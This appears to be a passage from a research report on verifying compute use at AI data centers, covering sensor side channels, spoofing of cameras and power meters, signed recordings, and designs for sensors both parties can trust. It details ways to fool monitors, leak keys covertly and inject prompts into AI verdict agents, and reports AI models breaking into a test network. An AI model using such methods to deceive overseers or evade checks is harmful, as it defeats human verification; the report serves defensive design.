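An inspection camera could be designed so that it can't recover secrets from the lights on the racks. The IAEA's cameras take still pictures, at most about one a second, and a camera that views a whole row of racks would show each light as a few pixels. The danger comes from cameras that can zoom in and record continuous video, particularly if outsiders can take control of them. An agreement could require fixed wide-angle lenses and a low picture rate, and the operator could cover the lights.

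Encryption keys can leak through sound as well. *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks and Discussion on their Case-Progressing Potential* (2019) mentions an attack by Genkin, Shamir and Tromer that recovered keys for the widely used RSA encryption method from the whine of a computer's circuits. The broad pattern of activity in that sound can be enough to reveal a key.

Cameras can pick up speech too. Nassi and colleagues describe several studies that recovered sound from video by analyzing how it moved nearby objects, again using the row-by-row recording of ordinary cameras. Another study recovered speech from virtual meetings by measuring the power light on the loudspeakers. In a server hall, noisy cooling equipment would probably drown out most conversation. Microphones are a more obvious concern because they record speech directly, and Baker's plan would use audio equipment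 in rooms that are supposed to hold no chips.

The verifier also has secrets to protect, since its cameras and meters sign their recordings with private keys and spend months in a building the operator controls. The IAEA's camera destroys its keys if anyone opens its core, but the operator could film a light or measure the supply current without opening anything. An operator who recovered a key this way could sign false recordings that would pass as genuine. Nassi and colleagues did not test inspection equipment, and careful designers would avoid the weaknesses these attacks exploited. It would still be sensible to test monitoring devices for such leaks before installing them.

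### How much applies to data centers

None of these experiments recovered secrets from a data-center GPU:

| What leaked | Sensor and distance | Readings per second | Hardware | What the attacker already had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (Maia and colleagues) | Magnetic sensor, a few millimeters from the power cable | 47,000 | Titan V and other graphics cards | Input size, number of inputs and a similar GPU |
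| Architecture (Xiao and colleagues) | Radio antenna, up to 6 m | 8 million, reduced to 10,000 | Five consumer graphics cards | Examples of the same kinds of layers, ideally from the same GPU model |
| 288 weights (Horvath and colleagues) | Probe directly over the chip | 20 billion | Embedded computer | Architecture and control of the inputs |
| Partial information on three weights (Horvath and colleagues) | Radio antenna, 1 m, through glass | 4 million | One consumer graphics card | Architecture, inputs and seven of every eight weights |
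| Text (Nuriyev and Kulp) | None | None | Not part of the test | Complete routing traces and a copy of the model |
| Text (Ding and colleagues) | Spy software on the same machine | Not applicable | Workstation processor and GPU | A copy of the model |
| Cryptographic keys (Nassi and colleagues) | Security camera at 16 m, or a phone close up | About 60,000 with the phone | Smart card and phone | A known weakness in the encryption |

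The best evidence from data-center hardware comes from the current-probe detectors built for verification, which reveal roughly what kind of job a GPU is running. Even this is sensitive, because a rival with these readings from a whole site could see when the operator began a large training run and how much of its hardware was serving customers. Any claim that sensors can recover more detail from this hardware is an extrapolation from smaller or older machines.

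Secrets would probably be harder to recover from an AI rack. Maia and colleagues easily isolated one GPU in a computer with several, as long as the power cables were more than 7 millimeters apart. In NVIDIA's current racks, however, all the chips in a tray share one power connection. Radio signals from the 72 GPUs in a rack would also overlap. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs' signals, but leave this to future work.

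A verifier would also have advantages that a spy lacks. It would know the GPU model, could leave its sensors in place for months, and would have reference recordings of known workloads, made with the operator's help. Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on a larger set of memory measurements from their own computers, then fine-tuned it for each card on 2,600 labeled radio recordings, about five minutes of signal in total. Kimpson's reference recordings lasted about an hour and a half. They are labeled by activity and not by layer, but an inspector who had also seen the code, as Scher and Thiergart propose, could probably add the missing labels.

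An operator should therefore assume that raw readings from a fast probe on an individual GPU could reveal a model's architecture, although none of these studies did this on a data-center chip. The readings could plausibly also reveal users' text if each GPU has its own probe and the model's experts are on different GPUs. A large model's weights look safe for now from a probe that measures electrical current, but this judgment is based on how difficult the attack was on much smaller targets, and better methods might later extract weights from recordings made today.

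## Experiments on deceiving cameras and sensors

While an operator worries that sensors will reveal too much, the verifier worries that their recordings are false. An attacker can falsify a recording in front of the sensor, inside its electronics, or after capture, and a defense that works at one of these points may not work at the others.

| Where it happens | Example | Would checking the signature expose it? | Main defenses |
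|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the sensor | A photograph before the lens | No | Unpredictable challenges, spot checks by people |
| In the sensor's electronics | Radio interference that alters a picture | No | Shielding, pixels that should stay dark, comparison with unlike sensors |
| After capture | Replayed, looped or AI-generated video | Yes, while the key is secret and the algorithm is sound | Time-stamped signing inside a sealed device |

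Most of the experiments assume an outside attacker, whom guards would keep from holding an antenna a few centimeters from a camera for hours. In AI monitoring, the attacker may be the operator, who owns the room, decides what goes into it and can work there for weeks. Attacks that need close or prolonged access therefore still matter.

### Light, sound and staged scenes

The crudest way to attack a camera is to shine a light into it. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, 2021) describes earlier work in which lasers blinded the cameras of driver-assistance systems. An attacker has slightly more control over cameras that record a picture row by row, because carefully timed light can brighten only some of the rows. These attacks need a clear line of sight, and a simple alarm for pictures that are suddenly too bright can catch them. An operator has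 a line of sight to every camera in the building, but would gain little from these attacks if the agreement treated a ruined picture like a missing one.

Lasers can also deceive microphones. *Light Commands* (2020) pointed a 5-milliwatt laser at a miniature microphone of the type used in phones and varied the laser's brightness in step with a tone. The microphone's output contained the tone, without noticeable distortion. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) reports that attackers can use the technique to give voice commands to a device from up to 100 meters away. It also suggests that checking for echoes could be a defense, since real sound arrives with them and a laser-made signal does not. An opaque cover that lets sound through should also help.

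An operator trying to fool a microphone in its own building would find it easier to play the previous day's fan noise through a loudspeaker than to use a laser, and the loudspeaker would also produce echoes. Similarly, an operator who had removed some chips could fool a power meter by connecting electric heaters that draw the same power. In both cases the sensor correctly measures a real sound or current, so the recording may contain no sign of the deception.

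### Challenges the operator cannot predict

A verifier can help expose a staged scene by changing something the operator could not have prepared for. The moving mirrors that Tobisch and colleagues tested do this for radio measurements, and Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors ask staff to do unscripted things on camera. A lamp in the camera's view that only the verifier can switch might be a cheaper, automatic version. If the lamp were randomly on or off in each of 20 pictures, a looped recording would match the sequence by luck about once in a million (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576). The lamp should also light the racks, so that the operator could not simply paste a bright spot into an old picture.

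This would expose a photograph or looped video, but perhaps not a fake that reacts to the lamp, which the operator can also see. A screen in front of the lens could brighten a fraction of a second after the lamp does, and a camera that takes one picture a second might miss the delay. The verifier could demand faster responses or choose challenges that are harder to simulate, such as asking a technician to open a particular tray. None of the proposals for AI sites includes a test of how well such challenges work.

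Engineers have tried related ideas on *active sensors*, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. If such a sensor stops transmitting at random moments, any signal it receives during those pauses must come from somewhere else. This makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out. *Sensor Security* (2022), a survey of attacks and defenses, lists one such scheme, PyCRA, as well as a paper on bypassing timing-based methods of detecting false signals.

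Spot checks are slower than cameras but harder to fool, because an inspector can walk behind a screen set up to deceive the camera. Suppose an operator stages a false scene for 30 days. If inspectors have a 1-in-30 chance of arriving each day, the chance that they come at least once is 1 − (29/30)<sup>30</sup>, or 64%. If they have a 1-in-7 chance each day, it rises to 99%. These figures assume that nobody warns the operator. With a warning, the operator could take down the screen in minutes, but returning several thousand missing chips would take much longer, so inspectors should examine the hardware as well as the camera's surroundings. Visits are unlikely to catch a deception that lasts only ten minutes, such as one that hides somebody swapping a tray.

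### Radio interference with cameras

An attacker can also leave the scene alone and change how the camera records it. Wires inside a camera act as small antennas, so a strong radio signal can create voltages in them. Köhler and colleagues tested this on two cameras with *CCD* sensors, a type that remains common in scientific and some industrial equipment. In a CCD, the charge from every pixel travels through shared circuits to a single amplifier. The brightness of a pixel is

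*Y* = *α*(*C*<sub>l</sub> + *C*<sub>m</sub>)

where *C*<sub>l</sub> is the charge created by light, *C*<sub>m</sub> is the charge added by the attacker, and *α* is the amplification. The sensor measures only the sum, so it has no way of separating the two.

Köhler and colleagues used an antenna 3 centimeters from a camera in a dark, shielded box to make a conference banner appear in the picture, clearly enough for Google's image-recognition service to read the text. They also found that interference could disrupt automatic barcode reading, which an inspector might use to check the labels on chips.

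The attack can only make pixels brighter, so it could wash out a person or add a bright pattern but could not make a dark rack appear in an empty, well-lit space. The researchers assumed that an attacker could not see the camera's output. Without it, they could not line up the false image with the start of each picture, so it appeared shifted, with distorted colors. This is a good reason for a camera to encrypt its pictures before they leave the case. The 0.1-watt transmitter could not cause substantial distortion from more than about 50 centimeters away, but more power or a directional antenna would extend the range. By the usual rule for radio in open space, reaching ten times as far takes a hundred times the power, or about 10 watts here, though the rule is only a rough guide at such short distances.

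Most cameras now use *CMOS* sensors, which have a measuring circuit in every pixel. Köhler and colleagues tried the same attack on a CMOS webcam and a CMOS surveillance camera, and it failed on both. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced colored strips and noise in CMOS pictures. They used about 30 times as much power, and their signal entered through a 16-centimeter cable between the sensor and a small computer. The vulnerability therefore seems to depend on the design of the whole camera and not just on the type of sensor. A camera with its sensor and electronics close together in a sealed metal core should be harder to disturb, although neither experiment tested one.

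Zhang and colleagues mainly studied how to detect the interference. Many sensors have a few columns of pixels under an opaque cover, which manufacturers use to calibrate black. No light reaches these pixels, so a sudden change in their values suggests that a signal has entered the electronics. On four CMOS sensors, the researchers measured how much the values varied within each picture and set a threshold at which the rates of false alarms and missed attacks were equal. Both rates were between 0.9% and 4.2%, depending on the sensor.

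Even at a 2.7% error rate, a camera that takes one picture a second would raise about 2,300 false alarms a day from its 86,400 pictures. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to fewer than two a day if the errors were independent, but would miss an attack that altered only one or two pictures.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that an attacker who changes much of a picture is very likely to be caught. If each altered row has a probability *q* of passing the check, *r* altered rows all pass with probability *q*<sup>*r*</sup>. Even if *q* is 99%, an attacker who changed 500 rows would go undetected less than 1% of the time. This calculation again assumes that the rows pass or fail independently, which is doubtful when a single signal disturbs them all.

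The method needs no extra hardware, but most manufacturers do not let users read the covered pixels, so the researchers had to imitate them by covering ordinary pixels. A verifier would need the manufacturer's help or a camera of its own design. The method would also fail to detect a laser or a photograph in front of the lens, because those attacks use light, which does not reach the covered pixels.

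Distance also protects cameras. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the antenna had no visible effect on the pictures once it was 20 centimeters away. If every camera is in view of another, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend, the second camera should record anyone who brings an antenna that close. But it would not reveal a transmitter that the operator had already built into the wall. The verifier could reduce this risk by choosing the mounting points late and looking behind them.

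### Interference with current sensors

Many power meters use a *Hall sensor*, whose output voltage is *V* = *kB*, where *B* is the magnetic field created by the current and *k* is a constant. *ReThink* (2024), a study of power inverters, explains that if someone adds another field, *B*<sub>A</sub>, the output becomes *V* = *k*(*B* + *B*<sub>A</sub>), so the meter's reading includes a current that does not exist. Interference can also affect the amplifier behind the sensor, which may push the reading up or down.

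The size of the error caused by interference varies a good deal. In *Electromagnetic Sensor and Actuator Attacks on Power Converters for Electric Vehicles* (2020), ten seconds of interference raised the average reading from 1.05 to 1.36 amperes while the true current stayed at 1 ampere. *Assault and Battery* (2023) tested interference on four commercial sensors intended for equipment such as vehicle chargers and solar inverters. It shifted one magnetic sensor's reading by the same amount regardless of the true current, while another sensor's error depended on the current. The interference had no effect on a third. A verifier should therefore test several sensor models under interference before buying one.

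An operator would want a sensor to read too low to hide work on its chips, or too high to make missing chips appear to be still running. A constant shift in the reading would corrupt an estimate of total energy and any bound on hidden computation calculated from it. It should have little effect on a detector like Gargiulo and Kulp's, because their coil records only changes in the current. To fool that detector, the operator would have to add a rapidly changing signal that made training resemble permitted work. None of these experiments attempted this, and none involved equipment as large as an AI rack.

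Comparing the meter with another sensor is an obvious defense, but its effectiveness depends on which sensor is used. *Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (2026) models an attack on a small local power network in which a detector checks whether the voltage and current readings behave as physics predicts. An attacker who understands the network can falsify both readings consistently, so the detector finds no discrepancy. Both sensors are electrical, so the same kind of interference reaches them.

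Sensors that work on different principles are harder to deceive together. If a power meter and a camera each miss a particular violation 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If one trick defeats both, the figure stays at 20%. Pairing a power meter with a coolant sensor would expose interference with the meter, because the two measure different things. But an operator who replaced chips with heaters would deceive both, since heaters also draw power and release heat. A camera might show the heaters, and a network tap would show that the missing chips had stopped sending data. Adding sensors does not always add security, so the verifier should choose each pair with a particular deception in mind.

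### Replayed and AI-generated video

After a camera has taken a picture, an attacker can replace the file or the video feed without going near the lens. The simplest substitute is an old recording. The attacker can also loop a short, quiet stretch of it, which could be quite convincing in a storage room where nothing moves. The random noise in real pictures never repeats exactly, so software can find a careless loop by looking for identical noise. To avoid detection, the attacker could add fresh noise to each copy. AI can now also generate new footage, including plausible scenes of technicians doing repairs.

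Software for detecting AI-generated video performs poorly on new generators. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on videos from nine generators. It scored them by how often they ranked a generated video as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors' average score ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of real videos, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the generated ones, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

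Other recent tests are also mostly discouraging. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), two general-purpose video classifiers averaged 52% and 56% on closed-source generators. *RobustSora* (2025) found that specialized detectors, which usually report accuracy above 90%, did worse on videos from newer commercial generators. Removing the generators' watermarks, as an operator forging camera footage would, lowered the tested models' detection rate by another 5 to 8 percentage points.

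The best contrary evidence comes from *Seeing What Matters* (2025), whose detector performed consistently well on old and new generators, except for two on which it did worse. Generators have improved since that result in mid-2025.

The detector in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) varied widely in accuracy between tests. It was 86% accurate on one generator missing from its training data and 97% on one category of an outside test set, but only 37% on videos that a model had made from a still image. The last figure is probably the most relevant to monitoring, because an operator forging a view of its own server hall would naturally start from a real picture. The detector had not trained on videos of this type, so training on them could improve its accuracy.

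None of these tests used footage from a fixed security camera. A verifier could compare a suspect recording with thousands of genuine pictures from the same camera, which might make forgeries easier to find. But the operator could study the room for as long as it liked and use the same detectors to select forgeries that pass. For now, it would be unwise to rely on a recording's appearance to judge whether it is authentic.

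### What a valid signature proves

Cryptographic signing is a much stronger defense against substitution. To expose replays as well as altered pictures, a camera can include in each digest *d* that it signs the time *t*, a running number *i* and the digest of the picture before it:

*d*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(picture<sub>*i*</sub>, *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, *i*, *d*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

*H* is a function whose output changes unpredictably if any part of its input changes. Deleting, inserting or moving a picture breaks the chain, so the verifier can detect a replay or a loop however realistic it looks. An AI-generated picture also fails because it has no valid signature. The signing has to happen inside the sealed part of the device, as it does in the IAEA's cameras, because the operator could otherwise change the picture before it reaches the signing chip.

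A time stamp is only as reliable as the camera's clock. If the camera has a live link, the verifier can send it an unpredictable number to include in the next digest. If the number goes out at noon and the signed digest comes back five seconds later, the camera must have signed it within those five seconds.

The verifier then knows that somebody used the camera's private key to sign that picture during that time. If the key is still secret, the picture is authentic, but the light entering the lens may not have come from the server hall. The camera would sign a photograph placed in front of the lens, and it would sign the false banner that Köhler and colleagues injected, because the interference acts before the camera calculates the digest. A power meter would also sign a reading distorted by a magnetic field or produced by a heater. Other misleading recordings that can carry a valid signature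 include GPU readings falsified before signing and a reference recording that contains hidden training.

Signing still helps against staged scenes because it forces the operator to deceive each camera physically, possibly in view of other cameras. Without signatures, one person with access to a server could replace the pictures from every camera at a site. Physically deceiving every camera at a site with about 230 of them would be a large and conspicuous job, though an operator who wanted to hide activity in one corner might need to deceive only two or three.

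### Cryptography has to be replaceable

Inspection equipment stays in use for a long time, and the design of the IAEA's current cameras is well over a decade old. A device's cryptography may become insecure before its lens or battery wears out.

This became a more pressing concern in December 2026. On December 2, American cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a new and valid discovery but would not name the affected algorithms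 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. This is one engineer's inference from the list of algorithms the NSA wants organizations to find, and Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not call those algorithms broken. Many small devices use these curves for their signatures. If Valsorda is right, signatures need replacing now, as well as encryption.

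For a monitoring system, a broken signature algorithm would be worse than a broken camera. An operator who could calculate a camera's private key from its public key could forge pictures that passed every check, without touching the camera. Old recordings would also lose their value as evidence, because nobody could distinguish a genuine 2026 signature from one forged years later. The verifier can protect itself by collecting the digests as the camera produces them. One 32-byte digest a minute would come to about 46 kilobytes a day. The operator could then not substitute different pictures later unless the digest function failed as well.

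Anyone who copies encrypted recordings today can keep them and read them once breaking the encryption becomes practical. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data for this purpose. Exposure would harm the operator most, since the recordings show its equipment.

Moving to the new algorithms once may not be enough. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organizations should "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. But Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic, whose AI had just found a theoretical attack on related mathematics, said it was somewhat less confident in two of the standards over the long run. Otto writes that the NSA, in its advisory, treats the ability to replace an algorithm as no less important than the algorithm's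 strength, and tells organizations to set priorities for equipment they cannot update. NIST calls the ability to replace algorithms *crypto agility* and applies the term to hardware and firmware (the software built into a device) as well as ordinary applications. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* advises organizations to make it part of their move to post-quantum algorithms.

If a sealed sensor's signing algorithm is fixed in the hardware, a successful attack on the algorithm could force the verifier to replace every device, which at a site like Meta's might mean 83,000 current probes. If the verifier can update the devices remotely, anyone who gains control of the updates can make a camera sign anything. The safest arrangement may be for inspectors to install updates in person, with both parties' approval. Each update could carry two signatures that rely on different mathematics, so that breaking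 one algorithm would not be enough to take over the camera.

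## Designs for sensors that neither side has to trust

Signatures help a verifier trust a recording, but they don't show the operator that the device that made it is safe. A camera or current probe contains chips and software that the operator did not make, and it may spend years beside the operator's most valuable computers. Its maker could hide a transmitter in it, or a circuit that disrupts those computers on command. Somebody at a factory or in a warehouse could also add such parts without the verifier or the operator knowing.

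The operator needs to know that the device sends out nothing beyond what the two sides agreed. The verifier worries that the device may not report truthfully, because it sits in a building that the operator controls.

### Network links and the December 2026 test

An intruder may not need hidden parts if the device has an ordinary network connection. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network it had built, succeeding in every run they completed. The network had stronger security than the one an AI model had first beaten in April, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours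 and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The test favored the models because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. So the result does not mean that anyone with the public version can break into a real company. But a state attacking a monitoring system might have a model without safeguards, and sensors spread over many sites might have nobody watching them for intruders.

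*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC responded to the result by urging organizations to reassess their resilience. Most organizations have to stay connected, but a monitoring system does not, because inspectors can collect its recordings in person or receive a few short messages over a dedicated link. The test is a reason to avoid connected sensors, but it does not show that isolated ones are safe, because it did not involve isolated devices.

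### Taking random units apart

The most direct way to look for hidden parts is to open the device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both parties agree on one simple, published design. The operator would oversee the devices' manufacture and assembly, scan them on delivery for anything extra, and take a random sample apart. The operator would also physically limit the amount and type of data the devices can send.

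A laboratory can check whether a chip matches its published design by removing its layers one at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by grinding many copies of the same chip down to different layers, though this costs more. A sensor's chips should be simpler than the AI chips it monitors, so this kind of check is more realistic for sensors than for GPUs.

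Random checks are good at finding a hidden function present in many devices, but they can easily miss one present in only a few. Suppose a site has 83,000 current probes, one for each GPU, and the verifier has altered ten. If the operator destroys 300 at random to inspect them, it has only about a 3.5% chance of finding an altered one. For a 95% chance, it would have to destroy about a quarter of them. The operator can take little reassurance from the covert-adversary argument, because a single well-placed probe might be enough for spying.

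The operator could make this harder by randomly assigning probes to servers after delivery, so that the maker could not aim an altered probe at a particular machine. When devices are retired, the operator would want to destroy them in case they had stored secrets, while the verifier would want to take them away to look for tampering. The best compromise is probably for both sides to examine them together inside the building.

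### The nuclear precedent

Even a thorough search of a chip might miss a hardware Trojan. Cankaya cites researchers who built one by changing only the *dopants*, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. It needed no extra circuits or layout changes, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting Trojans that add small analog circuits. They cite work suggesting that removing layers from selected parts of a chip may expose these circuits. But finding one known kind of alteration is easier than proving that a chip has not been altered at all.

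Nuclear inspectors have struggled with this problem for three decades. To confirm that an object is a warhead, an inspector has to measure its radiation, but detailed measurements would reveal the weapon's design. The usual solution is an *information barrier*, a machine that takes the measurement, analyzes it internally and shows only the conclusion. The weapon's owner has to trust that the machine leaks nothing else, and the inspector has to trust that it doesn't identify a fake as a warhead.

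Cankaya describes two such machines. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and showed inspectors only whether the object had passed. TRIS used custom hardware that could only compare a compressed radiation spectrum. Cankaya concludes that attempts to build anything much more complex have failed, and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

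Relying on one chip trusted by both parties is a serious weakness in any AI monitoring scheme. Even a proof that the chip's design is correct would not show that the factory built that design. A workload detector also has to do more than compare two spectra.

Commercial security chips do not solve the problem either. Many processors offer a *trusted execution environment*, which isolates a program, encrypts its memory and signs a statement of which program is running. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that outsiders cannot check how the manufacturer built the chip. Anyone who can certify the chip's keys could also forge convincing statements without having the chip. An operator with physical access can also attack the connection between the processor and its memory, and these chips were not mainly designed to resist such attacks. Gloria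 Z still thinks the approach could improve, because a few companies already sell products containing security chips with openly published designs. Cankaya would give work on mutually trusted processors a much lower priority.

### Two computers instead of one trusted chip

Cankaya's alternative assumes that the two sides will never trust the same processor, so each brings its own. Both processors receive the same data and do the same calculation, and a result leaves the building only if their results match. This comparison stops the verifier's processor from adding secret information to the result and the operator's from falsifying it.

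The parties then need to jointly inspect only the parts that route data, which can be very simple. An optical splitter, for example, can be two glass fibers fused side by side, so that light entering one comes out of both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making such parts easy to swap, so that either side can remove one at short notice and send it to a laboratory.

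An attacker could still practice on a replica until an attack worked reliably, but the attack would have to defeat several different machines at the same moment, every time. This protection depends on how different the machines are. If they share a component or a piece of code, one flaw in it could defeat them all. Aircraft and railways have long used redundant computers, but mainly to survive accidental faults, not attackers who look for a shared weakness.

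### Fingerprints leave, recordings stay

The most detailed design of this kind, by Cankaya and colleagues, would monitor network traffic with a device on every data cable leaving a cluster. Each device would calculate a cryptographic fingerprint, or *hash*, of each group of data packets and send the verifier only the hashes. A hash works like the digests that inspection cameras sign, and reveals nothing useful about the data.

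Together with Cankaya's later overview, the design works as follows:

1. The device sends out a fingerprint. The operator, who has a copy of the same traffic, calculates the fingerprint independently and confirms that the device sent nothing else.
2. The operator stores the traffic and lists what each part of it was, such as an answer to a user or a file transfer.
3. Days or months later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random.
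4. The operator has to produce the matching data inside a sealed facility in its own building. If the data is missing or does not match its fingerprint, the operator has failed the check.

As with random inspections of chips, a few thousand challenges would very probably expose an operator who misreported 0.1% of the records, no matter how much traffic the site produced.

Cameras and current probes could use nearly the same procedure. A camera would send out a fingerprint of each picture and keep the picture in the building. This would improve on the arrangement in Iran, where the IAEA left its recordings with the government in 2021 and never got them back. Random weekly challenges would have led to a prompt, documented refusal instead of a long wait, although fingerprints could not have forced Iran to hand over the recordings.

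Fingerprinting does not carry over safely from network traffic to current probes, because the operator has its own copy of the traffic but the only record of a probe's readings comes from the probe. The last digits of each reading are mostly noise, so the operator cannot tell whether they are real measurements. A dishonest maker could program the probe to choose those digits so that the fingerprint carried a hidden message. If each fingerprint carried 20 hidden bits and the probe sent one a minute, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 13 minutes.

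Cankaya and colleagues propose a *coin-flip protocol* for rewriting the technical labels on network packets, and it should help here too. Each party's device commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the two parties then combine the numbers, so neither can control the result. A probe could first commit to its recording, after which the parties would draw a joint number and calculate the published fingerprint from the recording and that number. Because the probe could not predict the number, it could not control the fingerprint.

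### Links that both sides can watch

A rigged transmitter could send a hidden signal along with a correct fingerprint by slightly delaying some messages or varying the color of its light. Cankaya's design deals with this by giving each party control of part of the link.

The verifier's device sends its message as light through a fiber. A splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator sees everything the verifier will see. The message then passes through the operator's repeater, which converts the light into an electrical signal and resends it with a new laser, on a schedule the sender does not control. The conversion removes variations in color, and the new schedule removes variations in timing. Since the operator could use the repeater to change the message, a second splitter returns a copy of the repeater's output to the verifier's device for checking.

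Messages in the other direction need a *data diode*, a link that physically carries data only one way. It has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. The operator can also monitor the fiber for light traveling the wrong way.

All of this also applies to cameras and meters, because the link handles only digital messages, whatever their source. A link that only sends data out would also prevent remote hackers from sending commands to the sensor. But some defenses against false recordings need incoming data, such as the unpredictable number that shows a picture is recent. An agreement could allow one short number of fixed length each minute, visible to the operator, and the device's circuits could copy it without ever treating it as an instruction. Software updates would need a different route, such as a visit by inspectors.

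Cankaya and colleagues have not built their device. They estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to demonstrate it and could start with a single AI server. Many of the components already exist, but experts have not yet tried to attack the complete system. A version for cameras or current probes would need its own tests.

### What noise changes

The network design requires the verifier to be able to rerun an AI job and get the same output, bit for bit. This should be possible if the operator records details such as the software version and how many requests the GPU processed together. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, under worst-case assumptions, allowing for small rounding differences could let someone smuggle 40 megabits of data per second out of a site with 200,000 GPUs by hiding it in the site's answers.

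Sensors need much more tolerance for variation between readings. If an operator runs the same job twice on the same GPU, temperature, timing and electronic noise will make the two current recordings differ. Two cameras side by side will also produce slightly different pictures.

| Check | Network traffic | Video | Power and other analog readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the stored record match the fingerprint? | Exact | Exact | Exact |
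| Does a second device record the same thing? | Exact | Approximate | Approximate |
| Does repeating the event reproduce the record? | Exact for AI jobs, if the operator logs enough detail | No | Approximate |

A successful challenge to a power recording therefore proves less than a successful challenge to network traffic. It shows only that the operator has produced the recording the probe made at the time. Whether that recording fits the declared work remains a statistical judgment, subject to false alarms and missed detections.

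Cankaya points out that a technical mismatch does not by itself show whether someone cheated or a component failed. An accused operator could blame the verifier's probe. That excuse would be much weaker if each party had clipped its own probe coil around the same cable and the operator's had recorded the same anomaly.

### The sealed evaluation facility

The raw recordings still have to be analyzed somewhere. Cankaya proposes a facility of perhaps three server racks inside the operator's building, cut off from every network. It would contain at least three small groups of computers from different suppliers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each group would check the same recording against the fingerprint and analyze it. If they agreed, a short verdict would leave through the monitored link. If they disagreed, nothing would leave and the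 parties would investigate.

Baker and colleagues describe a version with two layers of physical security. The verifier provides and guards the computers, while the operator controls the space around them and searches people as they leave. The facility could be on neutral ground, but the operator's secrets would then have to be sent there. Putting a facility in every data center would avoid this but create more places where secrets could leak.

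Power recordings are in some ways easier to handle here than network traffic. To check traffic, the facility has to rerun parts of the operator's AI jobs, which takes powerful chips. Cankaya would let an untrusted AI chip do the heavy calculation without telling it what answer the operator had claimed, and have a small trusted device compare the two answers. Scoring a five-second current recording with a random forest takes very little computing, so ordinary processors would do. Noise is not an obstacle at this stage because the recording is now a file, and three computers that do the same arithmetic in the same order should give it the same score.

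Video needs more judgment, because software has to decide whether a technician replaced a faulty tray or removed a good one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a representative of the verifier could examine sensitive data under the operator's supervision and take away only what they could remember. An AI agent might eventually do this job, with stronger guarantees that it would pass on only its conclusion. Cankaya mentions one such protocol in which the AI can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits.

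Cankaya also warns that these agents must resist *prompt injection*, in which text hidden in the data gives the AI new instructions. In camera footage, that text could be a sign on a rack. The operator controls what appears in the room, so the agent would need testing against prompt injection before anyone relied on its verdicts.

Even a short verdict can leak a secret through its timing. A dishonest computer could deliberately cause a disagreement at a chosen moment, so Cankaya proposes a limit on such faults. A sensor that sends the verifier only an alarm has the same problem. If it reports once a minute and the operator tolerates one false alarm a day, a dishonest sensor could convey about 10.5 bits a day by choosing the minute of the false alarm, and so send a 256-bit key in 25 days. Changing important keys every week would make the leak much less useful, and a lower limit on false alarms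 would slow it.

### Collecting less

The verifier should collect no more data than it needs, because any recording could leak. Gargiulo and Kulp tested how few readings their workload detector needed. It lost little accuracy when they cut the rate by a factor of 256, from nearly ten million readings a second to about 38,000. The detector was 94.6% accurate at the lower rate but only 92.1% accurate with twice as many readings, so small differences in accuracy probably mean little.

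At two bytes per reading, the full rate would produce about 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day, or 143,000 terabytes a day at a site with 83,000 GPUs. The operator could not realistically keep that much data for months in case of a challenge. The lower rate would reduce the total to about 545 terabytes a day, which is still a lot but more manageable.

However, Gargiulo and Kulp ran this test only on honest workloads. Their added rule for catching diluted LoRA has to distinguish the dip in current during a training update from the dips of an idle GPU. The idle dips contain high-frequency noise and a tone at 500,000 cycles per second. A probe taking 38,000 readings a second cannot detect that tone, so the rule would lose much of what it uses to tell the two apart. The lower rate may therefore work considerably worse on operators who cheat than on honest ones.

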